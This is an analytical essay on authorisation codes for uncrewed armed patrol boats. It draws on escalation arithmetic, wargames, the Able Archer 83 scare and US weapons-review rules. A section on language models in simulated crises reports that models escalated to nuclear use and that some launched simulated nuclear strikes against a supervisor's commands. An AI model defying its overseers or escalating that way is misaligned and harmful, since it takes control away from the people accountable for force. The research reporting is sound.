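Simple arithmetic can at least show how much a delay slows an exchange of fire. Suppose each side answers every shot with one of its own. If both answer automatically after two seconds, they fire 3,600 ÷ 2 = 1,800 shots in an hour. If both must wait five minutes for approval, they fire 3,600 ÷ 300 = 12. If only the coastal state waits, one shot from each side takes 302 seconds, so together they fire about 24 an hour.

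| Arrangement | Coastal state's shots in an hour | Neighbour's shots in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Both reply automatically | 900 | 900 |
| Both wait for approval | 6 | 6 |
| Only the coastal state waits, and the neighbour only replies | About 12 | About 12 |
| Only the coastal state waits, and the neighbour keeps firing | 12 | 1,800 |

If the neighbour fires only in reply, the coastal state can cut the exchange from 1,800 reactions to about 24 by waiting, even if the neighbour does not. That is nearly as good as having both sides wait. But nothing forces the neighbour to fire only in reply. If it keeps firing every two seconds, it fires 150 shots for each one the coastal state approves.

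Even when both sides wait for approval, the exchange of fire may keep growing. If each side answers with 10 per cent more fire than it has just received, the level of fire after 25 reactions is more than ten times what it was at the start. Two automatic forces reach that point in 50 seconds, and two forces that wait for approval reach it in two hours and five minutes. The codes give the governments two hours to stop the fighting, but it ends only if someone acts in that time.

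How long the exchange lasts depends heavily on how often the approvers refuse. If a refusal ends the exchange and they refuse one request in ten, an average of nine more shots will follow before it stops. If they refuse one in a hundred, the average is 99 shots, which would take more than eight hours at five minutes each. This assumes that the chance of refusal stays the same. In a real fight it would probably fall after the first deaths, when approvers would be angrier and more afraid.

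### What the other side makes of a pause

The neighbour may also misread the lull during a five-minute wait for approval. Laird warns that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat a lull as an opening, even when the other side meant it as a sign of restraint.

In a simulated Taiwan crisis described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), one version of the American National Security Council relied on AI and another had human leaders. The team playing China moved more aggressively against the AI council, partly because that council seemed to want to minimise confrontation. The human-led council also held back, deciding not to defend two groups of outlying islands by force, but it sent firmer signals, such as escorting ships through the Chinese blockade. The Institute cautions that the players on the Chinese team were Americans, who may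 have attributed their own thinking to China.

Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop game about uncrewed ships and aircraft that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution. The experts who took part concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for these craft even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. They thought this was the best way to reduce accidents and escalation driven by algorithms.

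This makes good sense for rules such as keeping a safe distance, which put a state at little disadvantage if the other side ignores them. Waiting five minutes to return fire is a much greater disadvantage, even if the boats may still shoot down incoming missiles at once. The coastal state could announce that it was holding fire, to make the neighbour less likely to take the pause for weakness.

### RAND's wargame

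*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, included a wargame set in a future in which China was the leading power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons. In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the designers wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions at that speed.

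The players set their weapons to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment, much like the driver who discards the steering wheel. The fighting spread until people died, although the designers had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. Wong recalls that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". In her account, the machines escalated in ways that the players did not expect and could not manage.

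RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. It also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that a side wants to de-escalate. If machines are worse at this, the patrol boat's software might miss a message that should make the officer withhold a code.

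RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends playing out more scenarios. The study did not compare the game with a version of the same crisis in which every shot needed approval, so it cannot show that approval would have prevented the escalation. The results also depend on what the game's designers assumed future weapons would do.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can repeat a simulated crisis much more cheaply if AI models play the leaders. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as national decision-makers. Their options ranged from trade agreements and messages to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military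 AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises the results. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence.

Those models are now old, and Payne, of King's College London, used newer ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. The models chose from 30 options adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn's 1965 "escalation ladder", which ran from peacetime disputes to all-out nuclear war. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time, each announcing an intention and then choosing an action that did not have to match it.

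Every game involved nuclear threats or alerts by at least one side. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level. Tactical weapons are for use on a battlefield, and strategic weapons are for use against an enemy's homeland.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or threats | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
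| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

Deadlines had a strong effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. It lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. If people respond to deadlines in a similar way, an officer could be tempted to use a code before it expires, but would have less reason to hurry if they knew a new one would be available.

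Payne's game also replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one on rare occasions, to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. Only the affected player knew it was an accident. Two of the three cases of strategic nuclear war began this way. The game had no authorisation step, but a code that was valid only for the action the player had chosen would have blocked both accidental actions. But in one of the two cases, the model had deliberately chosen an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes, and a code would have let that go ahead. Codes can stop an action that nobody with authority chose, but they do not restrain a leader who has decided to escalate.

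### How much the simulations prove

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that the escalation comes from the models. In their own games, described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The players found ways to avoid war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

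League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have settled the matter. Their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players at first set their own goals, and they could write any move instead of picking from a list. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. They also say that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulations. In Payne's main results, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or alerts. Both statements could be true, because a game counts as having nuclear use if either side used the weapons.

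Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer another explanation in War on the Rocks. They argue that the models learnt from writing about nuclear strategy that contains far more about coercion than about compromise, and that games between AI models reveal more about the models than about how people would fight. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, but it lists machine speed among the ways AI could make human leaders more likely to go to war.

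One study suggests caution about using language models as substitutes for people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 107 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models simulate the same players. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario.

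Newer work is moving towards standard tests. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. Standard tests make models easier to compare, but they would not by themselves show whether an approval step changes the outcome of a crisis.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varies the authorisation step while keeping the rest of the crisis the same, and such an experiment may not exist. Lamparth and colleagues varied an AI-enabled weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. They let players choose whether the weapon would fire automatically, only pick targets, or hold fire, so the level of authorisation was a result of the experiment. CSIS ran randomised crisis games in 2023, but varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI.

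A 2025 study of 12 language models by Xu and colleagues is more relevant. According to Fujimoto and Benz, some of the models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. This is a good reason to put the lock outside the model, but it concerns whether a model obeys a refusal. It does not show what happens between two states when one or both require approval.

To find out, researchers could run the same crisis in the strait under four arrangements, assigned at random:

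| Arrangement | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Both sides' weapons reply after two seconds | How far the crisis escalates without codes |
| Both sides' weapons reply automatically after five minutes | The effect of delay alone |
| On both sides, a separate player has five minutes to approve or refuse | The added effect of a person who can refuse |
| Only one side needs approval | The price of waiting alone |

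The second arrangement matters most, because without it nobody could tell whether a calmer result came from the approver's judgement or from the extra time. Some games should begin with a false alarm and others with a real attack. The researchers would count the shots, the deaths and the games that crossed a threshold chosen beforehand. They would also need to count justified shots that an approver blocked, since otherwise a side that never fired back would look like a success. Other games could let leaders release the codes in advance, to find out how soon they do it.

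The test would also need many more games than Payne's 21. If 60 per cent of the automatic games crossed the threshold and approval reduced this to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 100 games under each arrangement to have a good chance of detecting the difference, or about 400 across all four. That is feasible with AI players. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out whether goals or lists of options cause escalation, and such a study could also vary the approval step.

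Running one model 400 times would precisely measure that model, including its biases, so the researchers would need to repeat the work with other models and, on a smaller scale, with officers who have held such codes. The officers should wait the five minutes in real time while missiles appear on the screen.

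## Whether codes conceal escalation

An experiment of that kind could measure how many shots an approval step prevents. It would not show whether anyone outside the approval process could tell that the conflict was growing. Escalation can stay hidden from them even when every code is valid. The neighbour's navy cannot see the coastal state's private limits. A parliament may hear that every shot was "authorised" without learning how loose the rule was. An admiral who approves none of the small changes in a long series may never see their combined effect.

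### Limits the neighbour cannot see

Suppose the minister who holds the code for the patrol boat's missiles withholds it for a month. The coastal state regards this as considerable restraint, but the neighbour sees only a boat that carries missiles. When the minister then releases the code, the coastal state considers this the biggest step of the crisis, but the neighbour sees no change. Its captains go on taking risks that were fairly safe the day before, and its government has no reason to protest or back down.

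The coastal state may have a sound military reason for secrecy, since a neighbour that knew the missiles were locked could choose that moment to attack. But because of the secrecy, the state gets no credit for keeping the missiles locked for a month and gives no warning when it unlocks them.

### What "authorised" can hide from a legislature

After a shooting, a minister could tell parliament that an officer had authorised a patrol boat's fire. This would be true whether the officer had watched the camera and approved a single burst, or had sent a code valid for four hours and was asleep when the boat fired.

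American presidents have found similar leeway in the laws on the use of force, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its future AI. A president who uses limited force without asking Congress must report it within 48 hours and end the hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the government argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. In 2018 it argued that strikes in Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense.

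Uncrewed weapons could leave more fighting outside war powers laws. A 2014 bill, which Congress never passed, would have covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. Patell and Guest point out that an attack with new AI-derived weapons might involve no human members of the armed forces. A month of shooting by uncrewed boats could arguably fall outside such a law, even if an officer ashore had sent every authorisation code.

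Congress may not know that the weapon exists either. For some of its most secret programmes, the Pentagon may restrict certain information to the two senior members of each defence and intelligence committee and two of that committee's staff.

### Thirteen nights in the strait

Commanders can also lose track of what their own side is doing. In a hypothetical example, only an admiral may let a boat cross a disputed line, only the minister may release its missiles, and the officer ashore may change everything else.

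| Night | Change | Reason the officer gives | Boat-hours a night | Most attacks possible a night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One boat patrols for four hours, with up to two attacks | Someone has fired at a coastguard launch | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | A second boat joins | One boat cannot cover the whole area | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | Patrols last eight hours | Missile boats have appeared before dawn | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | The area ends a quarter of a mile from the line instead of one mile | Missile boats wait just outside it | 16 | 4 |
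| 10 | Each boat may make four attacks | Several vessels might attack together | 16 | 8 |
| 13 | A third boat joins to cover for repairs, then stays | The repairs took less time than expected | 24 | 12 |

Every reason is sensible, and no boat crosses the line or fires a missile, so nothing reaches the admiral. By night 13, the coastal state has six times as many armed boat-hours as on night 1 and could make six times as many attacks, much closer to the line.

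Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) cites Thomas Schelling's idea that escalation crosses thresholds that "distinguish new activity from more of the same activity". The officer sees more of the same because he or she compares each night with the one before, but a neighbouring captain who returns from two weeks' leave sees new activity without knowing the reasons for it.

The navy could require the officer to compare each change with night 1. If the admiral had to approve any plan that doubled the original boat-hours or attacks, the second boat would have needed approval on night 4. The navy would have to set the baseline before the crisis. Otherwise, the officer could make night 12 the new baseline and add the third boat without asking the admiral.

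### A decision made months earlier

Permission given in advance moves the decision to a time when few people are watching. Suppose that in March the minister approves a rule allowing the boats to fire on vessels that have just fired at the coastguard. One night in June, a boat sinks a vessel under that rule. If reporters ask who gave the order that night, the answer is that nobody did, because the minister had made the decision in March. Eisenhower's secret instructions to his nuclear commanders gave the same kind of advance permission.

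Defenders of advance permission can reply that the minister is accountable for the decision and that it is on record. The minister had time to take legal advice, and the signed rule shows what the government was prepared to do. An officer who approved the June shot in 72 seconds might have left no record except a keystroke, so an inquiry could probably learn more from the rule than from the officer's memory.

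The reply works only if someone other than the owner reads the record in time. US law normally requires the president to notify the congressional intelligence committees of a covert action within 48 hours of approving it, and before it begins. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president may tell only eight congressional leaders. If the president gives no prior notice, the law requires an explanation "in a timely fashion", a phrase that presidents and Congress have interpreted differently. Patell and Guest warn that the exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely. They suggest a fixed deadline and wider notice when a covert action might amount to a use of force.

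A record that the minister signed the rule in March cannot show that the minister foresaw the situation in June. If the rule had expired every month unless the minister renewed it, the minister would have had to reconsider it in May, when tension was already rising.

### Carson's case for secrecy

The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that concealment can help keep a war limited. His best-known example is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. American intelligence detected them, but the US government also kept the secret. According to Lawfare, it remained secret until the government released many documents about half a century later.

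Carson thinks both governments wanted to avoid a larger war. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* explains that secrecy hides an intervention from hawkish citizens who might demand a stronger response. Secrecy also suggests to the other side that the intervention will stay limited, since a government that wanted a wider war would have less reason to hide. Shulsky (2019) adds in *Secret Wars*, a review of the book, that the theory concerns limited wars, in which outside powers hold back part of their strength.

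The secrecy does not have to fool the enemy. According to Preble, who reviewed the book for War on the Rocks, Carson finds that the belligerents usually know who is involved despite attempts at concealment, and that the secrecy applies mostly to the public. In the book's *Conclusion*, Carson extends the argument to cyberconflict and to Iran's covert supply of weapons in Iraq between 2003 and 2011.

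Uncrewed weapons should make such secrecy easier. Lin-Greenberg, drawing on Carson, points out that a government can disavow a lost drone more easily than a lost aircraft, because no crew is killed or captured. If two uncrewed boats destroyed each other far out at sea, both governments might learn of it and say nothing, much as the American and Soviet governments did about their air combat over Korea.

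In the crowded strait, however, a code is unlikely to hide an attack from the neighbour's public, because ferry passengers would film the burning vessel and people would know within minutes. But the code would keep the neighbour's government from knowing whether an officer had approved the shot, the software had failed or the rules had changed. Hawks could use the footage to argue for escalation, and leaders who wanted to calm the crisis would lack the information they needed.

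Carson's mechanism also requires leaders to know what their own forces are doing. Moscow had chosen to send its pilots, so its silence about them was deliberate. The coastal state might be silent because the satellite link was down and nobody ashore knew that the boat had fired. The neighbour could mistake this ignorance for deliberate restraint, or the reverse.

Even where secrecy works as Carson describes, it weakens democratic control. A government that hides a clash from people who want a bigger war also hides it from opponents of war and from legislators who might have stopped the patrols.

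### When the lost weapon has no crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have reacted differently because the drone had no crew, but other things could have changed in that month, so Lin-Greenberg designed a wargame in which only the aircraft varied.

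In one wargame, 28 people with military experience were randomly assigned to seven teams, each playing the planning staff of an American air operations centre. In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. For four teams, the aircraft was a Predator drone. For the other three, it was a crewed aircraft used for similar work, and all four people on board died. Each team had 30 minutes to propose a response.

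All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the four teams that had lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One of them concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Two of those three teams also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

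Seven teams is a very small sample, but the split is unlikely to be pure luck. If three of the seven would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

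The players were all American, and no opposing team answered their moves. They were also military planners, and elected leaders might worry more about public opinion. The American response was similar, though, after a real loss in 2019, when Iran shot down a Navy drone worth $130 million. The United States replied with a cyberattack, and President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board the drone.

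### Restraint or hidden escalation?

The Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk on Lin-Greenberg's later book of the same name, reports his argument that drones also create a moral hazard. Leaders may use force more readily when it doesn't risk their own people's lives, which leads to conflicts that are more frequent but generally less intense.

Whether replacing crewed ships with uncrewed boats makes war more or less likely depends on how often they clash and how likely each clash is to start a war. Suppose crewed ships in the strait would clash five times a year, with a 2 per cent chance of war each time. The yearly risk is just under 10 per cent. If uncrewed boats clash 20 times a year, the risk per clash must fall to 0.5 per cent to keep the yearly risk the same. If it falls only to 1 per cent, the yearly risk rises to 18 per cent. The wargame and the survey measured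 responses to a single shootdown, so they cannot show which case is closer to reality.

The side that lost the machine is also the one that shows restraint. If the neighbour sinks an empty patrol boat, the coastal state may settle for a protest, but if the patrol boat kills four of the neighbour's sailors, the neighbour is in the same position as the three teams that recommended strikes. A coastal state that thinks of its boat as "only a machine" could easily forget this and send it too close.

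A mild response may also encourage further attacks. Lin-Greenberg reports evidence of this from another wargame, and several of his drone teams feared that doing nothing would invite more shootdowns. He expects responses to harden if repeated losses begin to weaken a state's forces. Each response may be real restraint, but a government that counts only its dead could suffer 30 such losses without noticing that it was in a serious conflict.

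### A lock binds the crew but not the state

Patell and Guest cite the coded locks on nuclear weapons as evidence that a state can lock a weapon reliably. They add in a footnote that such a lock restrains individuals, but the military as a whole can still launch. The coastal state fits locks because it worries about its crews and software, but its neighbour also worries about the coastal state's cabinet, which can order the code to be sent.

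To reassure the neighbour, the lock would have to bind the cabinet too. Patell and Guest consider weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack, a type that the engineer Eric Drexler called "active shields" in 1987. The idea is speculative and its requirements are severe:

- The neighbour must be able to confirm that the limit is in the weapon and that nobody can remove it later.
- It must also be able to check that the coastal state is not building other weapons without the limit.
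- The limited weapons must make up a large part of the arsenal. Otherwise the coastal state could simply attack with its crewed frigates.
- Neither side may be able to deceive the sensors. The coastal state could stage an attack on itself to unlock its boats, and the neighbour could disguise a real attack to keep them locked.

Such a limit would be awkward to negotiate, because each government would prefer a test that it secretly knew how to cheat. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit would be easier to agree on and harder to cheat. A weapon would only have to determine its location, which is much simpler than determining who attacked whom. They give the example of a Minuteman missile that disables itself if it enters a rival's airspace.

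The equivalent for the patrol boat would be a chip that cuts power to the gun when the boat is beyond the disputed line. The navy could load a new map after inspectors had examined the chip. A map that nobody could change would prevent this, but the coastal state could not then correct an error or redraw the line after a peace agreement. False satellite signals could still give the boat the wrong position.

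The neighbour can also learn from what the boats do. If they approach the line 200 times and always turn back, the neighbour can be about 95 per cent confident that they would cross on fewer than 1.5 per cent of similar approaches. This assumes that the approaches are independent and the rules stay the same, but a new minister could change the rules overnight. Patell and Guest call this problem a "type shift", meaning that a government's intentions today are weak evidence of its intentions after an election or after it has become much stronger.

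Patell and Guest argue that even modest evidence of restraint may be enough to stop a rival from striking first, because a rival is rarely certain that it faces an attack.

### What Able Archer 83 looked like from outside

An adversary that cannot read a coded message can often still record when it was sent, how long it was and which stations replied. In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the scenario, a Soviet invasion led to chemical warfare, then to limited nuclear strikes and finally to an all-out nuclear attack.

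According to a British intelligence summary of March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive, NATO had substantially revised its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, and headquarters put more emphasis on messages to lower units. The exercise also began at normal readiness, and messages brought forces to full alert on paper, one stage at a time, whereas earlier exercises had begun at full alert. Anyone listening would have noticed unfamiliar traffic that seemed to follow the steps towards war.

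American signals intelligence reported that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on alert and was preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, after more than 75 interviews, found that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". The board praised Perroots but thought he had acted on instinct, since nobody had given him guidance on what the Soviet changes might mean.

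In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles disputes that Moscow came close to attacking. He finds that the story rests largely on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. Gordievsky linked the alarm to RYaN, a Soviet project to detect signs of preparation for a surprise attack, such as full government car parks and museums moving their treasures. Miles shows from Eastern European archives that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Its organisers did not settle the list of 292 signs until 1986. Soviet officials had watched similar exercises calmly in earlier years, and Miles found no evidence in the documents that they considered striking first in 1983.

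The National Security Archive replies with an analysis published in February 1984, in which the Soviet General Staff complained that NATO's 1983 exercises had been difficult to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. The CIA wrote in a later study that it did not know how far the "war scare" reflected real fear and how far parts of the Soviet security apparatus had used it for their own ends.

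These findings are compatible if air force commanders took precautions that the political leadership never treated as a step towards war. Miles makes a strong case that Soviet leaders did not come close to launching a nuclear attack. His case is less reassuring about the alert itself, because a similar American alert could have given the Soviet commanders a better reason to worry. Many Soviet records remain closed, and in 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages on the episode, including Perroots's warning, from an official history it had already published.

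Stricter control by the coastal state may look like preparation for war. If the officer replaces one four-hour code with a new five-minute code every five minutes, the boat receives 48 messages instead of one. The neighbour cannot read them and may conclude that an attack is near. The coastal state could send meaningless messages on quiet nights to keep the traffic constant. This would prevent the false alarm, but it would also hide real preparations for an attack. Giving advance notice of an exercise or a new procedure would be more honest. In 1983 the US National Security Council tried something similar when it directed several key figures to stay out of Able Archer, to show that the exercise was only a rehearsal.

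### Telling prevention from concealment

An outsider does not need to read the codes themselves to judge whether they restrain a state. Four kinds of evidence would help.

| Evidence | Suggests that codes prevent escalation | Suggests that codes conceal it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Approvers refuse some requests even in the worst week | Almost every request passes |
| Changes to limits | Senior people decide on each large change, counting from the start of the crisis | Limits loosen repeatedly in steps too small for senior approval |
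| Disclosure to the adversary | The neighbour knows the main visible limits and hears when they change | The neighbour learns of a new rule when a boat acts on it |
| Access to logs | People outside the navy can see refusals, unused permissions and changed limits | The navy publishes only the number of authorised shots |

Refusal rates mean little unless someone knows how many requests deserved refusal. If 5 per cent of 500 requests are wrong, approvers should refuse 25, and a record of no refusals would mean they had approved every wrong request. A low rate could be healthy in a fleet whose strict limits keep its software from making many doubtful requests. A navy could also inflate its rate by having its boats send absurd requests. Planting requests with known correct answers would make the rate harder to manipulate.

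A navy may loosen a limit in good faith because the danger has increased. A better test is whether the reason still looks good to someone who was not there, and whether the navy restores the old limit once the danger has passed. The third boat in the strait fails this test because it stayed after the repairs were finished.

Disclosure need not include secrets that would help an attacker. The coastal state can announce that its boats will stay a mile from the line without revealing what identification score they require. If it later announces a shorter distance, the neighbour may well take that as a threat. But both governments will know the crisis has grown, and the neighbour can respond before the boats act on the change.

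Someone with no stake in the result has to be able to read the logs, and even a complete log can mislead. When the patrol boat rushed at a missile boat at night, the log showed no breach of any rule, so an investigator would also need the neighbour's radar recording.

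## How the arrangements are reviewed

An investigator can use the logs and the neighbour's radar recording to explain an incident in the strait after it happens, but other reviewers have a chance to find the fault earlier. Lawyers examine a weapon before a state adopts it, engineers test it, senior officials approve it, and a commander decides whether to use it on a given night. They have to repeat some of this work after an incident or a software change.

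### Legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty sets no common procedure, and reviews vary enormously between states, according to *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an article published by the Brazilian think tank CEBRI. The United States has not joined the treaty and does not accept Article 36 as binding customary law, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Its lawyers ask whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a specific rule bans weapons of that class.

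The words "in some or all circumstances" matter for codes because a code can change what the weapon does. The patrol boat may be lawful while it can fire only at vessels that have just attacked someone, but unlawful if a code switches it to "weapons free" among ferries. A lawyer should therefore review the widest set of actions that any code can unlock.

The weapons free setting is part of the boat's design, because engineers built it and an officer can select it. A legal review should therefore cover it, even though the official Red Cross commentary on the treaty accepts that a review can't be expected to foresee every misuse. If the navy never means to use weapons free in the strait, it can have the setting removed from the boat's software.

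Lawyers also need to know whether the boat keeps learning after launch. If it does, a boat that an officer authorised by code at 22:00 might behave differently by midnight. The ICRC considers that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning changes how it works after activation, because its user can no longer predict or explain what it will do.

The review should also cover security. In 2018 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that states acquiring such weapons must consider hacking, false data and the risk that terrorists will obtain them. A lawyer could reasonably refuse to clear a fleet whose boats all share one key, because an enemy who captured one boat might obtain the key to the rest.

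Sweden set up one of the first formal review bodies in 1974, with lawyers working alongside military, medical and technical specialists. If a weapon fails the review, the Swedish body can call for a different design or for limits on how forces use it. When a weapon is lawful only within such limits, its lawfulness depends partly on the codes that enforce them. The reviewer should find out who can loosen the limits later, because that person can invalidate the review's finding without telling the lawyers.

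### Testing every change of permission

Lawyers can judge a weapon only as engineers describe it to them, so testers have to check that the description is accurate. The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, however the Pentagon buys the weapon. Testers must also look for unplanned behaviour. DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire tests of autonomous systems and systems that use AI.

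Two technical terms in the directive apply well to codes. An "operating state" is the system's status at a given moment, and a "state transition matrix" describes how the system can move between states. A boat is in one state when its gun is locked and another when it is unlocked. Testers therefore have to examine both the permissions and the changes between them, including difficult cases such as a link failing just as a recall arrives.

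The number of possible changes grows quickly as codes are added. Six of the patrol boat's actions might need a code: following a vessel, crossing the line, jamming, firing warning shots, firing at a vessel and shooting down missiles. If the officer can switch each one on or off independently, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The link can also be up or down, which makes 128 states and 128 × 127 = 16,256 possible changes from one state to another. Running ten one-minute simulations of each change would take one computer about 113 days.

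Designers could reduce the testing by ranking the four actions against other vessels (following, jamming, warning shots and aimed fire), so that each permission includes the milder ones. That would leave five levels, counting the level at which all four are off. Crossing the line, missile defence and the link could each still be on or off, giving 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 states and 1,560 possible changes from one state to another. The same tests would then take about 11 days. The officer could no longer permit warning shots without also permitting jamming, which seems a minor loss.

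Many changes of state should be impossible, such as a gun unlocking while its link is down. Testers should try to force these changes as hard as they test the permitted ones, and they should also test the rules for restoring a lost permission.

Testers need far more runs to rule out rare mistakes than common ones. If a boat fires no wrongful shots in n independent runs, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would fire one in less than about 3 ÷ n of similar encounters.

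| Standard to be shown | Clean runs needed | Wrongful shots allowed in a month with 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | Up to 1 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | Up to 0.1 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | Up to 0.01 |

No navy can stage 300,000 encounters at sea, so most of the runs have to be simulations. Their results are only as reliable as the simulation's model of conditions such as rain and ferry traffic, so the reviewer should ask which conditions the testers also tried at sea.

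### Who approves an American autonomous weapon

Under the Department of Defense's directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. "Fielding" includes the operational use of a prototype, so a prototype also needs the second approval before it is used in operations.

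Before fielding, the officials verify that trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off. They check that the weapon resists tampering and cyberattack, that lawyers have completed their review, and that someone will watch for changes in how and where forces use it. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

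The central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The American delegation told the UN in 2018 that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". This flexibility is sensible, since a gun defending against missiles needs different rules from one aimed at ships, but it leaves the officials to decide what is appropriate in each case. For a weapon with codes, they could ask who holds the code for each action and what the weapon does if that person never answers.

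Whether the code holder must be human is disputed. The 2023 version of the directive changed the 2012 version's "human operator" to "operator". The CEBRI article argues that this leaves room for a company's AI to activate the weapon, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person" and the law treats companies as persons. It disagrees with Paul Scharre, who, according to CNAS, led the group that drafted the 2012 version, and who wrote in February 2023 that there was no need to worry about "bots controlling bots".

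Scharre's reading is more natural, since the same glossary describes a remote operator as someone not "physically on the platform", which would be an odd description of a company. But reviewers can easily remove the doubt for codes by requiring that a human hold the signing key and that no software be able to sign without that person.

### Exemptions and waivers

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review. The first is a semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode, which attacks only targets an operator has selected. The second is a supervised system that defends bases or crewed ships and vehicles by intercepting sudden or mass attacks. The third is a supervised system that defends uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The fourth is a weapon that uses non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. The Pentagon's purchasing rules must require someone to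 record the reason for each exemption, before development and again before fielding.

If an American service owned the patrol boat, its functions would fall in different places.

| What the boat can do | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only at targets the officer picks, with no other mode | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The same, plus an autonomous mode that a code keeps locked | Yes | The mode exists even if nobody unlocks it |
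| Jam a vessel's radar | No | The force is non-lethal and aimed at equipment |
| Shoot down missiles aimed at the boat, under supervision | No | It defends an uncrewed vessel |
| Fire at a missile boat that is attacking it, under supervision | Arguable | A warship is military equipment, but it has people on board |
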